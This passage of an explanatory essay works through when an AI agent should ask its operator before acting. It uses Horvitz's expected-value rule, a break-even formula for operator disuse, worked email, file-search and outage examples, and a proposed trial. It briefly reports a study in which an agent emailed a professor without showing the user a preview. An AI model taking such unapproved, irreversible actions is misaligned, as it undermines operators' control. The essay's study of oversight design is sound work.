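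The results should be split by type of email, because she might catch most of the mistakes in messages to customers and almost none in messages to suppliers. In that case, approving supplier emails adds hours of delay and catches very few mistakes, and she may not notice if those approvals stop.

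## Deciding whether the delay is worth it

An agent that could help can act, ask or do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave a rule for choosing among these and used it in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated from its wording how likely she was to want a calendar appointment. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in the details for her to edit and save.

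### Horvitz's rule

The value of each option depends on whether the user wants the service. If *p* is the probability that she does, the expected value of acting is

*p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

where each *u* is the value of one outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form, and the system picks the option with the highest expected value.

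If the only choices are acting and doing nothing, the system should act when *p* is above the threshold

*p*\* = *L* / (*L* + *G*)

where *L* is what an unwanted action loses compared with doing nothing, and *G* is what a wanted action gains. If an unwanted action does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system should be at least 75 percent sure before it acts.

Asking adds a second threshold. A needless question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but a user who wants the service would rather get it without being asked. The values below are invented to illustrate this.

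| | She wants the appointment | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With these values, the system should do nothing if *p* is below 31 percent, ask if *p* is between 31 and 80 percent, and act if *p* is above 80 percent.

The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and lowering its value from 0.2 to 0 raises the upper threshold to 84 percent. Doing nothing does more harm when the user wants help and is in a hurry, and lowering its value from 0.4 to 0.2 brings the lower threshold down to 24 percent. LookOut's users could set the values or the thresholds themselves, which gave them some control over when it asked.

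### What the rule leaves out

Suppose the manager's agent is 95 percent sure that she would want it to send its email to the supplier. With the values above, it should send the email without asking. But if she then withdraws its permission to send email because it didn't ask, the rule doesn't count that loss, since it values one decision at a time.

A designer could allow for the loss by giving a lower value to acting without asking. But she would have to know how much lower, and that depends on decisions the agent hasn't reached yet. If the agent writes 20 emails a week and each saves the manager six minutes, losing the permission means the manager spends two more hours on email every week from then on.

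Zhou and colleagues also point out that Horvitz's rule covers single decisions, not long tasks. Their checkpoint model covers long tasks, but it minimises the time for one task and doesn't account for whether the user comes back with another.

Two newer papers do cover longer-term effects. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) describes a planning model in which an AI system weighs how much its help would improve the user's performance now against the risk that she will disengage or switch it off. Steyvers and Mayer worry that too much help drives people away, and questions could do the same.

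*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that offer help unasked, extends Horvitz's approach to sequences of decisions. It also calculates the value of asking a question as the expected value of continuing with the answer, minus the value of continuing without it, minus the burden of asking. If no possible answer would change what the agent does next, asking only adds that burden. For example, a manager who approves every draft as written gives her agent no useful information.

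Tang and colleagues add that a question may still have value as politeness or for the relationship between user and agent. This value would include any effect on later use of the agent, but they don't estimate the size of that effect.

### Adding the effect on later use

Let *V* be the value of the agent's work over some period if the operator uses it fully, and let *C* be the cost of asking her over the same period. Let *d*₁ be disuse when the agent asks and *d*₀ disuse when it doesn't, each measured as the share of the work's value that she gives up. Asking pays when

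(1 − *d*₁)(*V* − *C*) > (1 − *d*₀)*V*

The left side is what she gets from an agent that asks, and the right side is what she gets from one that doesn't. As long as *V* is positive, this is the same as

*d*₀ − *d*₁ > (1 − *d*₁)*C* / *V*

So asking is worth the delay only if the disuse it prevents exceeds roughly the share of the agent's value lost to asking. The exact threshold is slightly lower, because an operator who has stopped using the agent no longer answers its questions.

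Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent makes 200 decisions a week and each saves the operator six minutes, so *V* is 1,200 minutes. Each question takes her four minutes, and disuse is 5 percent when the agent asks.

| Decisions it asks about | Cost of asking | Value she gets with asking | Disuse that asking must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 minutes | 1,064 minutes | 6.3 percentage points |
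| 50 | 200 minutes | 950 minutes | 15.8 points |
| 100 | 400 minutes | 760 minutes | 31.7 points |
| 200 | 800 minutes | 380 minutes | 63.3 points |

If the agent asks about 20 decisions a week, asking is worth the delay if disuse would otherwise be above 11.3 percent. If it asks about all 200, that threshold rises to 68.3 percent, so each additional weekly question has to prevent about a third of a percentage point of disuse. That may be likely for the first few questions, about emails to customers, but it is hard to believe for the two-hundredth, about which folder to search.

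The 6.3-point figure assumes that being left out of 20 decisions makes the operator use the agent less for all 200. If she restricts the agent only on those 20, the calculation should cover only them. They are worth 120 minutes, asking about them takes 80, and asking has to prevent 63.3 points of disuse, the same as when the agent asks about everything.

The manager's case passes even this stricter test. She withdrew the permission, so an agent that doesn't ask saves her no time on email, while one that asks saves her 38 minutes a week. But not asking would save managers in her position an average of 60 minutes a week if only half of them withdrew the permission.

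The evidence so far favours the stricter test. In the controller experiment that Lee and See reported, a fault in one controller didn't lower trust in the others. Pochampally and colleagues found that students adjusted their trust to each task. After the agent emailed a professor without a preview, their trust on the next task was the highest of the session. Weeks of unwanted emails might affect trust in other tasks more than one email did.

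### Changing the assumptions

The cost of asking depends on the circumstances, so the table changes one of them at a time while keeping questions at 20 a week and disuse at 5 percent.

| Change | Net cost of asking | Disuse that asking must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 minutes | 6.3 points |
| Each question also keeps a colleague waiting for 10 minutes | 280 minutes | 22.2 points |
| Asking catches one mistake a fortnight that would take an hour to repair | 50 minutes | 4.0 points |
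| The operator approves in 10 seconds without reading | 3 minutes | 0.3 points |

**Waiting for an answer can hold up other people.** *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes this problem in Electric Elves, a system the researchers' own group used for more than six months. Each member had an agent that could, for instance, reschedule a meeting if its user was running late. If the agent asked its user and waited, it could hold up everyone at the meeting, but if it decided for itself, it could get the decision wrong, because it often didn't know where its user was or what she intended. The paper reports that a rigid choice between the two "failed dramatically".

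They replaced it with a sequence of steps. An agent could ask its user, wait five minutes and then decide for itself. It could also tell the others that the meeting would start late, which inconvenienced them but gave the user more time to answer. The calculation here should count everybody's waiting time. If each question kept five people waiting for ten minutes, asking would have to prevent 85.5 points of disuse to be worth the delay.

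When the operator catches a mistake, the repair time she saves offsets the time lost by asking. If this saves an average of four minutes per question, it makes up for the delay even if asking has no effect on disuse. If 5 percent of the agent's decisions are wrong and she catches half of the mistakes, she breaks even when each would have taken 160 minutes to repair. If she catches only 17 percent, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, each repair would have to take almost eight hours.

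Operators pay less attention to each question as the number of questions grows, so they don't catch proportionally more mistakes. If an operator catches half of the mistakes when she gets 20 questions but 15 percent when she gets 200, she catches only three times as many mistakes with ten times as many questions. Operators may also be more likely to turn the questions off, as many users of Claude Code did with its approval requests.

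The case in the last row of the table can mislead anyone who estimates the burden of asking from a log. Once the operator approves by reflex, asking seems to take almost none of her time, and it may even keep her using the agent, because she feels she has a say. Her response time is therefore of little use without some measure of the mistakes she catches.

**An agent that isn't worth using.** Suppose 30 of the 200 decisions are wrong and each takes an hour to repair. The agent saves 1,200 minutes, but repairs take 1,800, so *V* is −600 minutes. (With a negative *V*, only the first form of the inequality holds.) Avoiding this agent isn't disuse, and adding an approval button would do harm if it led the operator to keep using the agent. Even if she reviewed all 200 decisions and caught half of the mistakes, she would save 900 minutes of repairs, spend 800 reviewing, and still lose 500 minutes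 a week.

This is a reason not to treat use of the agent as the goal. Tang and colleagues similarly warn that a system should not automatically maximise trust, engagement or acceptance. Someone deciding whether an agent should ask must first establish that its work is worth having.

### An order of choices

Few operators will calculate any of this for each action, but they can sort actions by whether anyone can undo them, whether other people will see them, and how much time there is. Mistakes are harder to repair when nobody can undo the action. An action that others see can embarrass the operator before she knows about it. The time available determines whether she can answer at all.

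| Can it be undone? | Will others see it? | Time available | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Any | Act and report |
| Yes | Yes | Minutes or more | Act unless the operator uses a veto |
| No | Yes or no | Longer than she usually takes to answer | Ask first |
| No | Yes or no | Shorter than that, but minutes | Ask with a time limit, then follow an agreed default |
| Yes or no | Yes or no | Seconds | Follow rules agreed beforehand |

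This order is a judgement from the evidence, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Pochampally and colleagues suggest similar rules, such as always asking before sending an email, never asking before searching files, and asking once about saving files and remembering the answer. Their study couldn't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of visibility to others. Irreversibility ranks higher in the table because a correction can repair some of the embarrassment of a visible mistake but can't bring back a deleted file.

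Tang and colleagues propose separate permissions for reading, drafting, reversible changes, messages to outsiders and irreversible commitments. In their scheme, the agent needs permission however useful the action would be. Under the break-even formula, by contrast, enough saved minutes could justify any action. A company should therefore first decide which actions its agent may never take without consent, and use the formula only for the rest.

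Designers who set a time limit also have to decide what the agent does if the user doesn't answer. LookOut treated silence as a no, and its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Electric Elves could treat silence as permission to act. An agent should do that only if doing nothing is likely to cause more harm than a mistake would, not when waiting is merely inconvenient. Users of Electric Elves also wanted guarantees, so Scerri and colleagues let them forbid or require particular actions in advance.

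An agent can often do part of a job without asking. When LookOut couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week in her calendar and left her to schedule the appointment. An email agent can write the draft straight away and ask only about sending it, which shortens the wait.

### An email, a file search and an outage

The agent should ask the manager before sending her email to the supplier, because the email can't be unsent, someone outside the company will read it, and it can usually wait an hour. If the supplier stops taking orders at 10:30 and the manager hasn't answered by 10:20, the agent could ask a colleague who has authority to approve the email. The manager could also decide beforehand that the agent may send routine order confirmations without her review when a deadline is near.

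**The file search.** Searching a folder for a payment deadline changes nothing, and nobody else sees the search. A question would take up four of the six minutes that the search saves, and students who used OpenClaw only moderately wanted the agent to ask. The agent should search and then report what it opened. Private files are an exception, because nobody can undo having read them. A rule about which folders the agent may open would protect those files without requiring a question before each search.

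Suppose a company's online shop goes down at three in the morning and loses $100 a minute. The agent can restart the server or restore the database from a backup. The engineer on call takes 20 minutes on average to answer, so waiting for her costs $2,000.

A needless restart costs $500, which is less than the delay costs, so asking would lose money even if she stopped the restart every time. The agent should restart the server and tell her. Restoring the wrong backup would destroy the night's orders, which are worth $30,000, so the agent should wait for her if the chance that she would prevent that mistake is above 1 in 15.

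A time limit can make asking worthwhile even when a mistake is less likely. If she answers within five minutes half of the time, asking and waiting that long costs at most $500. It prevents half of the mistakes she would have caught, so asking is worthwhile once the chance of such a mistake is above 3.3 percent. An agent that has to ask also needs a plan for getting no answer, because the outage may have taken down the channel it uses to reach her. Scerri and colleagues give temporary communication failure as one reason an agent shouldn't simply wait for its user.

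These decisions are easier to make in advance, during the day. The engineer and her manager can agree which repairs the agent may make alone, whom it should contact next and how long it should wait. An agent with only seconds to act depends entirely on such rules, as the fighter pilots' collision avoidance system did.

### Measuring the difference in disuse

A company can estimate most of the quantities in the formula. It can use a sample of tasks to estimate the value of the agent's work, and response times and planted mistakes to estimate the cost of asking. If its agent already asks, its records show how much disuse remains. The company will know least about how much higher disuse would be if the agent didn't ask, because the same operator can't work under both arrangements at once.

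Results from other systems differ so much that they give little guidance. British rail signallers worked without automatic route setting in 1 of 24 observed sessions, about 4 percent. If disuse of an agent were that low, asking about 20 decisions couldn't be worth the delay in the example, even if it eliminated disuse. In the first of Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments, 68 percent of participants declined to use a model that they couldn't adjust, compared with 24 percent when they could adjust it a little. Reducing disuse by 44 percentage points would easily justify 20 questions, though not 200. But adjusting a forecast is different from answering an agent's questions.

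Studies of agents don't show how much disuse would follow from the 1.86-point drop in trust that Oh and colleagues measured. Tang and colleagues examined 13 representative studies and test sets for agents that offer help unasked, and none measured the long-term value of stepping in compared with staying silent. The largest deployment among them covered 1,508 students over a semester, but by design its records didn't link sessions to individual students, so it couldn't show who had stopped using the system.

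A company could measure the difference directly in a trial that randomly assigns operators to one of two versions of the same agent. One version would ask before it sends a message or makes a change that nobody can undo, and the other would take the same actions without asking and report them immediately. If colleagues share an agent or discuss their experiences with it, the company should assign whole teams rather than individuals.

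Operators would agree at the start to use whichever version they got, so an agent that acted without asking would not be disobeying anyone. They would be free to restrict or switch off any function, and the company would leave the AI model and its instructions unchanged throughout.

Equal quality is harder to arrange, because operators who see drafts will correct some of them. A reviewer who doesn't know which operator or version a draft came from could correct serious mistakes in both groups' drafts before they go any further. Any remaining difference in use would then come mostly from being asked. A company that only wants to know whether to switch asking on could leave the reviewer out, since fewer embarrassing mistakes are part of the benefit. It would learn the total effect of asking on disuse, but not how much of that effect came from having a say.

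The trial should last at least six months, long enough for operators to get tired of the questions or used to the surprises. Tang and colleagues recommend recording every occasion on which a system could have helped, including those when it stayed silent. Here the log should cover:

- every task the agent could have done, and who did it
- whether the agent asked, and how long the operator took to answer
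- whether she opened, changed, refused or undid its work
- every permission she withdrew or restored, with the date and her reason

The main result would be the share of suitable work that operators in each group leave to the agent, weighted by the time saved. The company would need to count everyone it assigned to a group, including those who gave up on the agent in the first week, because they are the people the trial is meant to study.

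A company needs a large trial to detect a small difference in disuse. If it counts the operators who have stopped using the agent, it needs about 290 in each group for an 80 percent chance of telling 11.3 percent disuse from 5 percent, and more if it assigns whole teams to groups. Fewer than ten in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 63 percentage points. A small company could therefore find out on its own whether the agent should ask about everything, but it would need to pool its data with other companies to find out whether 20 questions a week are worth asking.

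Tang and colleagues suggest another design, the micro-randomised trial, which randomises whether the system steps in at each opportunity. Each operator then supplies hundreds of comparisons, which would suit measuring how long questions take and how many mistakes they catch. The design is poorly suited to studying disuse, because an operator whose agent asks half of the time experiences a single unpredictable agent, and if she switches it off, nobody can tell which of its decisions was responsible.

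Neither design could cover every action, because no company should let an agent delete customer records without asking just to see how its staff react. The trial would have to keep to actions that the company would accept whether or not the agent asked first, such as routine emails to suppliers.
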